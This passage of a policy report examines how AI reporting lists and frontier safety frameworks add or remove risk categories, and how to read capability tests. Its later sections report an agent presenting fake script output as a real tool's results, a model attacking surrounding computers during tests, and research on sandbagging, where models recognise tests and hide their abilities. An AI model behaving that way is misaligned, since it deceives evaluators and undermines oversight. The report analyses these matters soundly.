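Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification. Without a changelog and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from an unjustified weakening. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty applies equally to adding a category, removing one, and moving a threshold in either direction.

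The justification doesn't have to meet any standard of proof, and no official has to approve it. A company that removed a category on 1 March could release a model on 10 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. If the law had been in force in April 2025, OpenAI's paragraph on persuasion might well have satisfied it. The law also doesn't define "material", so a developer could describe a narrower definition of a category as a clarification and publish no justification.

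The duty is still useful because critics can compare the stated reason with the company's own criteria, as Mowshowitz did. Customers, journalists and legislators can then put pressure on the company. But *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient", citing companies' own warnings that their models might help with biological threats.

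Another weakness is that the duty may not cover the lists that companies use to decide whether to release a model. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI promises to publish justifications for material updates to the new document within 30 days, but it could apparently drop a category from the Preparedness Framework without triggering the duty. California might reply that the two documents form a single framework, since the new one refers readers to the older one for details of how OpenAI decides on releases.

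Anthropic also keeps two documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves wider legal requirements to be dealt with separately, and its compliance framework for SB 53 covers cyberattacks, AI sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy's thresholds omit radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic promises to publish any new version of the policy by the day it takes effect and to record what changed. That is faster than California requires, but the promise is voluntary, and Anthropic's board can change it in consultation with the company's Long Term Benefit Trust.

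### The four risks in the EU's Code of Practice

Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's Code must all assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A signatory can add to this list, but it can't remove any of the four by revising its own framework. To remove one, it would have to persuade the EU to change the Code, or stop following the Code and show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Meta chose not to sign the Code in 2025.

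The Code therefore led OpenAI to put manipulation back on its list, though only in the document for regulators. California's law would not have required this, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes manipulation as including influence operations, election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes. It also uses roughly California's threshold for harm instead of the much higher one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has not said that new evidence changed its mind about persuasion.

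Fixed categories prevent a company from dropping a risk because it is inconvenient or because rivals ignore it. They also let regulators compare companies. But a company must keep reporting on a risk even if it has strong evidence that its models don't pose it, and officials may be slow to add a danger that the drafters missed. Anthropic seems to accept this trade-off. In June 2026, it proposed that the law require developers of the most capable models to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and answer to a government agency for the results (Anthropic, 2026).

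OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names harmful manipulation as a risk but sets no capability tiers for it. It sets three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, all with descriptions and examples. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and repeats its view that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The AI Office could press OpenAI to define a tier, but until OpenAI does, no test result can show that one of its models has become too manipulative to release.

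## Testing whether a model has or lacks a dangerous capability

Even when a developer has defined a threshold clearly, a model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than its success. If a model fails fifty times to break into a well-defended computer, it may be incapable, it may succeed one time in a hundred, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools. A developer that wants to rebut the EU's presumption about very large models faces this problem.

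Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to misuse. A developer needs stronger safeguards if its own staff can get a model to cause a harmless stand-in for real harm. Even if the staff fail, someone who puts in more effort might succeed.

### One success and many failures

A model's success on a test is strong evidence of a capability only if the model did not look up the answer, guess it or make up the result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives examples from tests of ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs. The agent identified a username on a simulated web server more often than other models did, but probably by trying many names rather than by breaking in. When it could not run a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

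Some capabilities, such as help with weapons in Moran's bill, depend on a comparison with people working without the model, so even a genuine success is not enough to show that the model has them.

Failures need some arithmetic. Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

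p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is the rate above which n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. For large n the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 50 failures the bound is 5.8%, close to the approximation of 3/50, or 6%. It falls below 1% after about 300 failures in a row.

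A success rate of 5.8% could still be dangerous. At that rate, an attacker who made another fifty attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

In July 2025 OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on the simulated network of a small online shop. It ran 30 trials without help and another 30 in which it gave the model a rough plan of attack. The model failed every trial. The 30 unaided failures put the upper bound on its success rate at 9.5%, with 95% confidence. A model with that success rate would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts. The failures with a plan also suggest that the model lacks the capability, since a model that can't carry out a plan is unlikely to devise a better one.

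OpenAI also warns that its usual confidence intervals can be too narrow when scores are near 0% or 100%. It calculates them by repeatedly drawing random samples from the model's attempts. If every attempt failed, every sample contains only failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The formula above avoids this problem.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but often they aren't, because the same badly worded prompt or broken tool can spoil every trial. If there is a 20% chance that a hidden fault makes success impossible throughout, even an excellent model has at least a 20% chance of scoring zero. More trials on the same set-up can't reduce that chance to 5%, so the testers can't establish any upper bound.

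This kind of fault occurred when SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. During two of the tests, the agent apparently stopped carrying out long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores fell below those of o3, an older OpenAI model. Asking it more questions in that state would have produced more low scores but little evidence about what it could do when working properly.

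The choice of tasks matters too. Testers can learn a lot about how a model handles one hacking puzzle from fifty attempts at it, but they learn more about its general hacking ability from one attempt at each of fifty puzzles. Either way, the bound does not cover methods of attack that the testers left out.

### How a test result should change a regulator's mind

The upper bound describes which success rates are consistent with a run of failures. But a regulator usually wants to know how likely the model is to have the capability, which also depends on how likely that seemed before the test and how often the test is wrong.

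Suppose that, before testing, the regulator puts the chance at 30%. The test detects 80% of the models that have the capability and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Test is positive | Test is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 300 models with the capability | 240 | 60 |
| 700 models without it | 35 | 665 |

Of the 275 models that test positive, 240 have the capability, so a positive result raises the chance that a model has it from 30% to about 87%. Of the 725 that test negative, 60 have it, so a negative result lowers the chance to about 8%.

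If the testers make less effort and the test detects only 50% of capable models, it misses 150 of them. A model that tests negative then has about an 18% chance of having the capability, while one that tests positive still has an 81% chance. Weak testing therefore reduces the reliability of negative results much more than that of positive ones.

In an earlier example, the regulator could delete a capability only if the chance that it met the listing criterion was at most 20%. If the same rule applied to a single model, a negative result from the weaker test would be just enough to remove the model from the list. If that test detected only 40% of capable models, the chance that the model had the capability would be 21% after a negative result, and the model would stay on the list.

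A second negative result helps only if the two tests can fail for different reasons. After one negative result from the better test, the chance that the model has the capability is 8%. A second negative result reduces it to about 2% if the tests' errors are independent, but leaves it at 8% if the second test repeats the first test's errors.

These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to find. To measure how often a test misses a dangerous capability, testers would need many models they already knew had it.

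### Elicitation and the gpt-oss study

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tried different prompts, extra software to help the model work through long tasks, and a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse requests. OpenAI still described its results as a lower bound, because longer runs or more training might reveal further abilities.

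Refusals can make a capable model look incapable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), four models refused or gave deliberately safe answers to between 0.1% and 30% of the questions on one biology test. OpenAI counts both as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This may overstate what a model knows, but it prevents a developer from lowering a capability score by training the model to refuse.

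Refusals are especially poor protection for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can train the model to stop refusing. Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical experts, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

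The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals almost to zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained it further on biology, using a web browser, expert datasets and laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, hacking puzzles in which finding a hidden code proves success.

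The biology results show that testing the released version can be misleading. The released model scored zero on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team trained it for that task.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model mainly with o3, which OpenAI had judged below its High threshold. A model meets that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. The two scored about the same on SecureBio's tests.

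Fine-tuning made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The model still scored below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and neither model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

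OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then released the weights.

This is much better evidence of inability than a test of the released model would have been. In terms of the earlier example, the fine-tuning raised the share of capable models that the test would detect. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. They used fairly little training data and basic software tools, and they did not restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Many of the hacking attempts failed because the model managed its time poorly or stopped too soon, which better software might partly correct.

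The comparison with o3 also left little room for error in biology. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had described its models before ChatGPT agent, which included o3, as "on the cusp" of High. A model that roughly matches o3 could be over that threshold if the tests slightly underestimate its capability.

Such an error would be hard to correct, because OpenAI cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Better fine-tuning methods invented years later can be applied to the same weights. A regulator could add the model to a reporting list, but that would not affect the existing copies.

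### Acting when nobody can rule a capability out

Developers have often treated a model as dangerous without showing that it was. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had this ability.

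Opus 4 had clearly outperformed the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks related to such weapons. Some outside testers reported that Opus 4 behaved differently from any model they had tested before. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved too, but did not come close to the threshold.

Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold (Anthropic, 2025). The company therefore had to assess whether a model was unlikely to cross the threshold without surprising advances in widely available methods for improving models after their main training. Inconclusive evidence led to the stronger safeguards, which included classifiers that block dangerous answers and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the weights.

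In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The results were mixed:

- On open-ended questions about errors in laboratory protocols, the agent scored below the median expert's 42%.
- On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, it beat 80% of the PhD-level experts but not their consensus answers.
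- On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.
- Seven outside experts found it very knowledgeable, but some of its errors could have set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

OpenAI's main argument was that although each new model had been only slightly better than the one before, several small improvements could together put a model over the threshold. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with its immediate predecessor, since a developer could then keep finding that nothing important had changed.

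Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence.

Testers can never rule out a capability completely, so a "cannot rule out" standard requires someone to decide how small the remaining chance must be. In the earlier example, a negative result left an 8% chance, which one official might ignore and another might find alarming. A law that used the phrase without a number or an agreed set of tests could cover almost any advanced model.

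In February 2026, OpenAI defined the phrase more precisely for cybersecurity. It used capture-the-flag puzzles to test whether a model could find and exploit flaws, real web-application flaws to test consistency, and simulated networks to test complete attacks. A model had to do very well on all three to be considered High, but this would not prove that it was High, because the simulations lacked active defenders and other features of real networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI treated it as High. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short because it was not consistent enough.

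These tests are useful mainly for ruling the capability out. Suppose a set of them detects 98% of capable models but also flags 40% of the others. If a model initially has a 30% chance of being capable, a negative result would lower that chance to about 1%, while a positive result would raise it only to 51%. The method depends on the tests being easy enough that a dangerous model would almost never fail them.

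Whether a model passes a test can also depend on small differences in score. On the web-application test, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI gave each model three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the scores differ by about three successes out of 102 attempts. If the pass mark were between the two scores, chance could easily have determined whether each model passed.

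Further tests can sometimes settle the question, as they did within a month for OpenAI's Astra, described in the previous section. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach the Critical threshold by developing, without human help, working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

OpenAI reported on 1 September that Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws. The model might have encountered some of the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did well and, during the test, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments led by experts, it escaped a browser's protections to run commands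 on the computer and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

An attack on an unknown flaw is particularly good evidence, because the model cannot have memorised the answer. But the threshold refers to many systems, so one successful attack would not have met it. OpenAI still had to judge whether success against a few hardened targets meant Astra could attack many others.

Developers do not appear to have publicly downgraded any model. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the extra protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it is not known to have done so. OpenAI still treated the versions of GPT-5.6 it released in August 2026 as High in both biology and cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026). The US government lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after the model's safeguards were improved, so that decision was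 not a downgrade either.

Even a negative finding may not lead to weaker protection. The technology site gentic.news reports that Anthropic judged Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to have crossed its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons but not the one for novel weapons. The company still introduced protective measures for both.

A developer has little reason to seek a downgrade. It has already paid to build the safeguards, further tests are expensive, and it will probably replace the model within months. It may have more reason under a law that imposes audits or fines, so the lack of voluntary downgrades does not show that developers would rarely ask for removal from a mandatory reporting list.

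### Models that recognise tests or underperform on them

A capable model might fail a test because of the testers' mistakes, but it may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model hiding a dangerous capability to avoid restrictions on its release from one holding back when doing safety work, such as reviewing code for flaws. Hiding a dangerous capability directly undermines the evidence for taking a model off a list.

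A model that recognises a test can behave differently during it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI created tests that tempt a model to attack the surrounding computers instead of completing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the tests. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language news report, reports that OpenAI remains concerned about models recognising tests and therefore tries to make them more realistic. These tests measure behaviour rather than capability, but a model that recognises a capability test could likewise fail it deliberately.

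Sandbagging lowers the share of capable models that a test detects. In the earlier example, suppose a quarter of the capable models that the test would have caught deliberately fail it. Detection falls from 80% to 60%, and the chance that a model has the capability despite a negative result rises from 8% to about 15%. Repeating the test may not help, because a model that hides its ability once may do so every time. The 5.8% bound from fifty failures would then be invalid, because the failures would all have the same cause.

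Deliberate underperformance can hide a model's ability to exploit a flaw, but it affects positive results much less, because a model can't produce a working attack without that ability.

Researchers are looking for signs of sandbagging in models' patterns of answers. A model looks suspicious if it gets hard questions right but misses easy ones on a single topic. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested this idea on a benchmark of harmful requests, using a cutoff that would flag 10% of models that weren't sandbagging. The method caught models that underperformed selectively, but it largely missed those that underperformed on everything, because they looked like models that were simply weaker.

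Comparing a model's results with a reliable record of its genuine performance can reveal underperformance, even if it occurs on every test. A developer might have such a record from earlier in training, but an outside regulator testing a new model probably wouldn't.

Other methods examine the model's written reasoning or use probes, small classifiers that look for signs of deception in its internal activity. According to the review in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), probes vary in performance from one model to another and are poor at detecting kinds of deception they were not built for. A probe that finds no deception therefore doesn't settle whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it, and the result needs the same caution as a failed capability test.

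The same review describes attempts to recover hidden abilities. Researchers train "password-locked" models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret password, and then try to restore their full performance without the password. Because the researchers know what each model can do, they can measure how often a method works. These experiments provide some of the missing error rates, though a model that learned to sandbag by itself might hide its abilities differently.

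Further training can recover such abilities, which is another reason to prefer tests that fine-tune the model, like those on gpt-oss, when a developer wants to prove that a model lacks a capability. These tests require access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, so an outside laboratory that can only send questions to a finished model has much weaker evidence of what the model lacks.

### From one model to a whole category

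As the first section explained, tests of today's models are not enough to justify removing a whole category from the list. Results from one model may not apply even to another from the same company. Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 belonged to the same generation, but only Opus 4 came near the company's weapons threshold.

Finding one model with a dangerous capability is enough to show that some models in a category have it. Showing that none do is harder. If a regulator tested twenty models and found the capability in none of them, up to 14% of all such models could still have it, at 95% confidence, even if the twenty were a random sample and every test were perfect. The sample also excludes future models, which are likely to be more capable.

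Such evidence can go out of date quickly, as it did in cybersecurity. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below OpenAI's High threshold for hacking. Six months later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and by September 2026 it had placed Astra at Critical. If a regulator had deleted the category in August 2025 because no current model qualified, developers would have stopped reporting on hacking shortly before the first model qualified.

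Negative tests of existing models can therefore support deleting a category only if there is also reason to expect that later models will not pose the danger either. OpenAI needed such a reason when it stopped tracking persuasion, even if its models at the time had tested negative.

A regulator cannot forecast when a model will cross the threshold if every score so far is zero, because there is no trend to project. In July 2025 no OpenAI model could complete the simulated attack on the online shop without being given part of the solution. OpenAI therefore also recorded intermediate steps, such as finding the web server or obtaining a password. Models can make progress on these steps while their overall score is still zero, so a regulator that asked for these partial results would have earlier warning that a category was about to matter.

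## Whether removal should need more evidence than addition

Because failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, a legislature might require stronger proof to remove a capability from a reporting list than to add one. A comparison of costs somewhat supports this, though less than one might expect.

### A simple cost model

Let p be the chance that a capability is hazardous, L the yearly loss that reports would avert if it is, and c the yearly cost of reporting to developers and the government. Reporting is worth its running cost when:

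p × L > c

Suppose L is $50 million and c is $2 million. (All the amounts in these examples are hypothetical.) The break-even point is then 2/50, or 4%. If there is a 5% chance that the capability is hazardous, reports avert an average of $2.5 million in losses a year, which is more than c, so they are worth requiring. If the chance is 3%, they avert only $1.5 million and are not worth requiring. The same break-even point applies whether or not the capability is already on the list.

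Starting to report also costs money, because the government has to design forms and developers have to set up ways of collecting the data. If this one-off cost is $5 million and the regulator spreads it over five years, a new listing costs $3 million a year, and the break-even point for addition rises to 6%. The break-even point for removal stays at 4%, because the $5 million has been spent whether or not the reports continue. At 5%, the regulator should therefore keep a capability that is already listed but should not add a new one.

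Sunk set-up costs thus justify an asymmetric burden, but the asymmetry is fairly small and comes from making addition harder. The gap narrows if new developers keep entering the market, since they have not yet paid for their systems. If these developers would have to spend $2 million on set-up over the next five years, keeping the listing would cost $2.4 million a year, and removal would be justified below 4.8%.

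Even without set-up costs, using the same 4% bar for both decisions would often require more evidence for removal than for addition. Suppose studies of whether a capability is hazardous are as reliable as the test in the previous section, which detected 80% of real cases and gave a false alarm in 5% of the others. If experts initially give an unlisted capability a 1% chance of being hazardous, one positive study raises it to 14%, which is enough to add it. If they give a listed capability a 60% chance, one negative study lowers it to 24%, a second to 6% and a third to 1.4%, provided the studies' errors are independent. The regulator therefore needs one study to add a capability and three to remove one. A legislature that also sets a stricter standard for removal may be correcting twice for the weakness of negative studies.

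### Arguments for a stricter removal test

If the possible harm is severe, the regulator should list more capabilities and remove fewer, but it has no reason to treat a listed capability differently from an equally dangerous unlisted one. If L is $500 million instead of $50 million, the bar for addition falls from 6% to 0.6% and the bar for removal from 4% to 0.4%.

Another argument is that a mistaken deletion may be hard to undo. Barnett argues that governments may be unable to tell when they are about to lose the ability to restrain AI, and should keep their options open while doing so is still easy. Restoring an entry on a reporting list should be easier than regaining control of AI chips that have spread around the world, but it could still take years.

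Suppose a regulator takes three years to add a dangerous capability it wrongly left off the list, and one year to remove a harmless one it wrongly included. Omitting the dangerous capability costs $48 million a year after deducting the cost of the reports, or $144 million over three years. Listing the harmless one wastes $2 million. Ignoring set-up costs, the break-even point falls from 4% to about 1.4%. But the three-year delay is the same whether the regulator wrongly refuses an addition or wrongly removes an entry, so the 1.4% applies to both decisions.

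Removing a category also ends the reports that could show the removal was a mistake. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a similar problem in lawsuits. People challenging an AI system need clear evidence to support a request for a company's records, but often cannot get that evidence without the records. Somebody who wanted to restore a removed category could likewise need evidence from the reports that had ended.

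Refusing to add a capability also leaves the government without data, but another year of data costs much less for a capability that is already listed. Suppose a listed capability has a 3% chance of being hazardous. Another year of reports would cost $2 million and avert an average of $1.5 million in harm, a net cost of $500,000, so removal looks right. But suppose the reports would certainly reveal a hazard that nobody would otherwise notice for five years. The extra year then brings a 3% chance of saving a net $48 million in each of the other four years, worth about $5.8 million. Even if the reports had only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the hazard, the gain would be about $580,000, slightly more than the net cost of the extra year.

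For an unlisted capability, the same one-year experiment would also incur the $5 million set-up cost. It would be worthwhile only if the reports were almost certain to reveal a hazard. This is a better argument for asymmetry than severity or slow relisting, but it weakens over time, because if five years of reports have revealed nothing, a sixth year probably won't either.

A regulator might also want a stricter test for removal because developers, who gain most from it, will supply much of the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on US federal AI policy, discusses the risk of "information capture", in which companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. But companies can also do this when they oppose an addition. In both cases, the regulator should discount one-sided evidence or commission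 its own.

The same is true of proposals to put the burden of proof on developers. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), these proposals share the reasoning that developers know more about their models than regulators do and should bear the risk of demonstrating compliance. Developers know more before additions as well as removals, so the duty to hand over test results, suggested earlier for removals, could cover additions too. The regulator would still decide what the results meant.

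### Arguments against a stricter test

Critics of strict removal rules worry that lists will only grow. In July 2026, US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum complained that nearly 97% of the species ever placed on the endangered species list were still on it, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform*. He wanted the government to measure success by recovery and delisting. Grist's *Trump is gutting the Endangered Species Act*, however, credits federal protections with a key role in saving nearly 300 species from extinction.

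Both figures can be right. A species may need decades to recover, so a long stay on the list does not prove that the removal test is too strict. A similar figure would be harder to defend for AI capabilities, because software makers and hospitals can improve their defences within a few years.

A long list can also produce reports that nobody reads. Suppose officials receive 200 reports a year but can properly study only 100. If half go unread and the loss that reporting averts falls from $50 million to $25 million, the break-even point doubles to 8%. The government could hire more staff or shorten the forms, and investigators may still find an unread report useful after an accident. But keeping a harmless category on the list "to be safe" leaves officials less time for the dangerous ones.

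Small developers also object that reporting costs them a larger share of their revenue. A $100,000 report takes 10% of the revenue of a company with $1 million, but only 0.002% for one with $5 billion. That is a good reason to give small developers a shorter form or free help with testing, but removing the category from the list would also exempt large companies, which can easily afford to report.

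Finally, a strict removal test may discourage additions. Suppose this time that removing a harmless capability takes three years and adding a dangerous one takes one year. A mistaken listing then wastes $6 million, while a mistaken omission loses $48 million, and the break-even point rises from 4% to 11%. A regulator weighing these costs would leave off a capability with a 10% chance of being hazardous, although it would have listed the capability if removal had been quick. The public would then get fewer reports, even though the strict test is intended to protect it. The regulator can avoid this by making new listings temporary, if the law allows it.

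### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

Researchers have also disagreed about how much evidence governments need before regulating AI at all. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard can stop governments from getting the evidence they need.

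Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on packages is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a ban, but consider it a reason to adopt a disclosure rule. The worst result they foresee from requiring developers to register large models is some unnecessary paperwork, which they call practically negligible compared with the risks.

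They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration, risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025, and the United States had adopted only one, a government AI institute.

Casper and colleagues think c in the cost model is tiny, so even a small chance of harm justifies reporting. This lowers the threshold for both addition and removal. The argument is convincing for a short registration form but less so for the EU's systemic-risk duties, which combine reporting with testing and security. If a listing cost $10 million a year, the break-even point would be 20%.

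Casper and colleagues also point out that companies have a reason not to write down dangers. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design problem could be used against the company in court. Removing a category from the list might therefore end the internal records as well as the reports, and an investigator could not later reconstruct the missing years.

The dispute was partly about motives. Casper and colleagues compared some calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and complained that five of the article's seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies. An acknowledgment that several authors had unlisted affiliations later appeared on the article's website. These ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't show it is wrong. A regulator can use the same delaying tactic to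 avoid a deletion, since it can always ask for another study.

The two sides were closer on reporting than this suggests. A reporting duty is hardly "highly committal", and by July 2025 supporters of evidence-based policy were calling for more disclosure by developers and monitoring of harm after release. Some also wanted governments to agree in advance how they would respond to particular findings. For a reporting list, this would mean writing the removal criterion when the regulator adds the capability, before anyone knows which result would suit them.

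*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) applies the EU law principle of proportionality to how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand. A required test must provide useful information about the risk, be the least burdensome of the equally effective options, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. The paper proposes weighing that burden relative to the developer's size.

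Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and continuing until the evaluators are confident enough. Their example is a model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. In one inexpensive test, HonestCyberEval, evaluators show the model the code containing the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. Success on the test is only a weak sign of danger, so the regulator might require a more realistic and expensive one. A small developer with a weak model could therefore leave the list cheaply, as long as the testers had made a proper effort to bring out the model's abilities.

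*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests that when experts disagree, assessors should ask whether the same action would be justified under every credible reading of the evidence. If a regulator could delete a capability only when its chance of being hazardous was below 4%, credible estimates ranging from 1% to 3% would justify deletion. If they ranged from 2% to 10%, only some would justify it, and the regulator should look for a less drastic option. The paper also recommends justifying the required evidence by how severe an error would be and whether it could be reversed. This allows different standards for addition and removal but does not assume they should differ.

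### The Endangered Species Act and the "same standard"

Under the US Endangered Species Act, two federal agencies list species according to their risk of extinction. The agencies say the same factors govern listing and delisting, but people have argued for years over what that means.

The Act also requires recovery plans, which set measurable goals for taking a species off the list. In *Friends of Blackwater v. Kenneth Salazar* (2012), a federal appeals court considered whether those goals were binding. The Fish and Wildlife Service had delisted the West Virginia northern flying squirrel although it had not met several goals in the squirrel's plan. Judge Ginsburg, writing for the majority, held that the plan did not bind the agency. Judge Rogers dissented, arguing that the Act's plain text required the agency to meet the goals and that it had revised them without the required notice and consideration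 of public comments. On Rogers's reading, a species could have to stay on the list even if it would not qualify to be added.

The agencies have since rewritten their rules more than once. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2024) allows delisting only if the best available data "substantiate" one of four grounds. The species must be extinct or recovered, or new information must show either that it does not meet the definition of an endangered or threatened species or that it is not a separate species. The agencies explained that they would consider the same factors as for listing, but would not delist without sufficient evidence that the species no longer needed protection, so a species apparently stays on the list if the evidence is inconclusive.

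In November 2025 the agencies proposed going back to their 2019 rules. According to the Federal Register (2025), those rules set the same standards for delisting a species as for "a decision not to list" it. Read literally, this means a species should come off the list whenever the evidence would not have been enough to put it on. The same inconclusive evidence could therefore keep a species listed under the 2024 rules but remove it under the 2019 rules, even though both use the same factors. Section 313 of the US chemical law, under which the 2014 petition failed for nine chemicals, works like the 2019 rules.

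The 2019 rules would also make it easier to correct an old mistake. Under the 2024 rules, an agency that realised it had misread the original data, but had no new information, would have no obvious ground for delisting. The agencies argue that the Act requires the same criteria for listing and delisting, and that regulations cannot "artificially constrain the decisionmaker".

The proposal drew on a presidential order to review rules that burden energy production, so its supporters had aims beyond legal consistency. The Fish and Wildlife Service published two other rules under the Act in July 2026, but neither changed the delisting standard, according to National Law Review's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026).

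A species that the agencies wrongly delist may also have to wait to be relisted. Solmaz (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts ban on killing, trapping threatened species* that more than 500 species were awaiting evaluation for possible listing in July 2026. Species that have never been listed face the same queue, so the backlog is a reason for caution about refusing to list a species as well as about delisting one.

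An AI law that requires "the same standard" for adding and removing capabilities should state whether this means the same criteria or the same outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. It should also let the regulator correct a listing that was wrong on the original evidence.

### Comparing the remedies

A legislature can reduce the cost of mistakes without simply demanding more proof for removal.

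| Remedy | Result if the evidence is inconclusive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tests | Depends on the wording | A borderline capability may go on and off the list repeatedly |
| Sunset | The listing ends | A busy regulator may let a dangerous capability drop off |
| Scheduled review | The listing normally continues | The regulator may postpone the review or repeat its old conclusion |
| Lighter reporting before full removal | Developers send shorter or less frequent reports | A short report may leave out signs of danger |
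| Reporting threshold well below the danger threshold | Developers report before anyone has shown danger | More reports concern harmless models |

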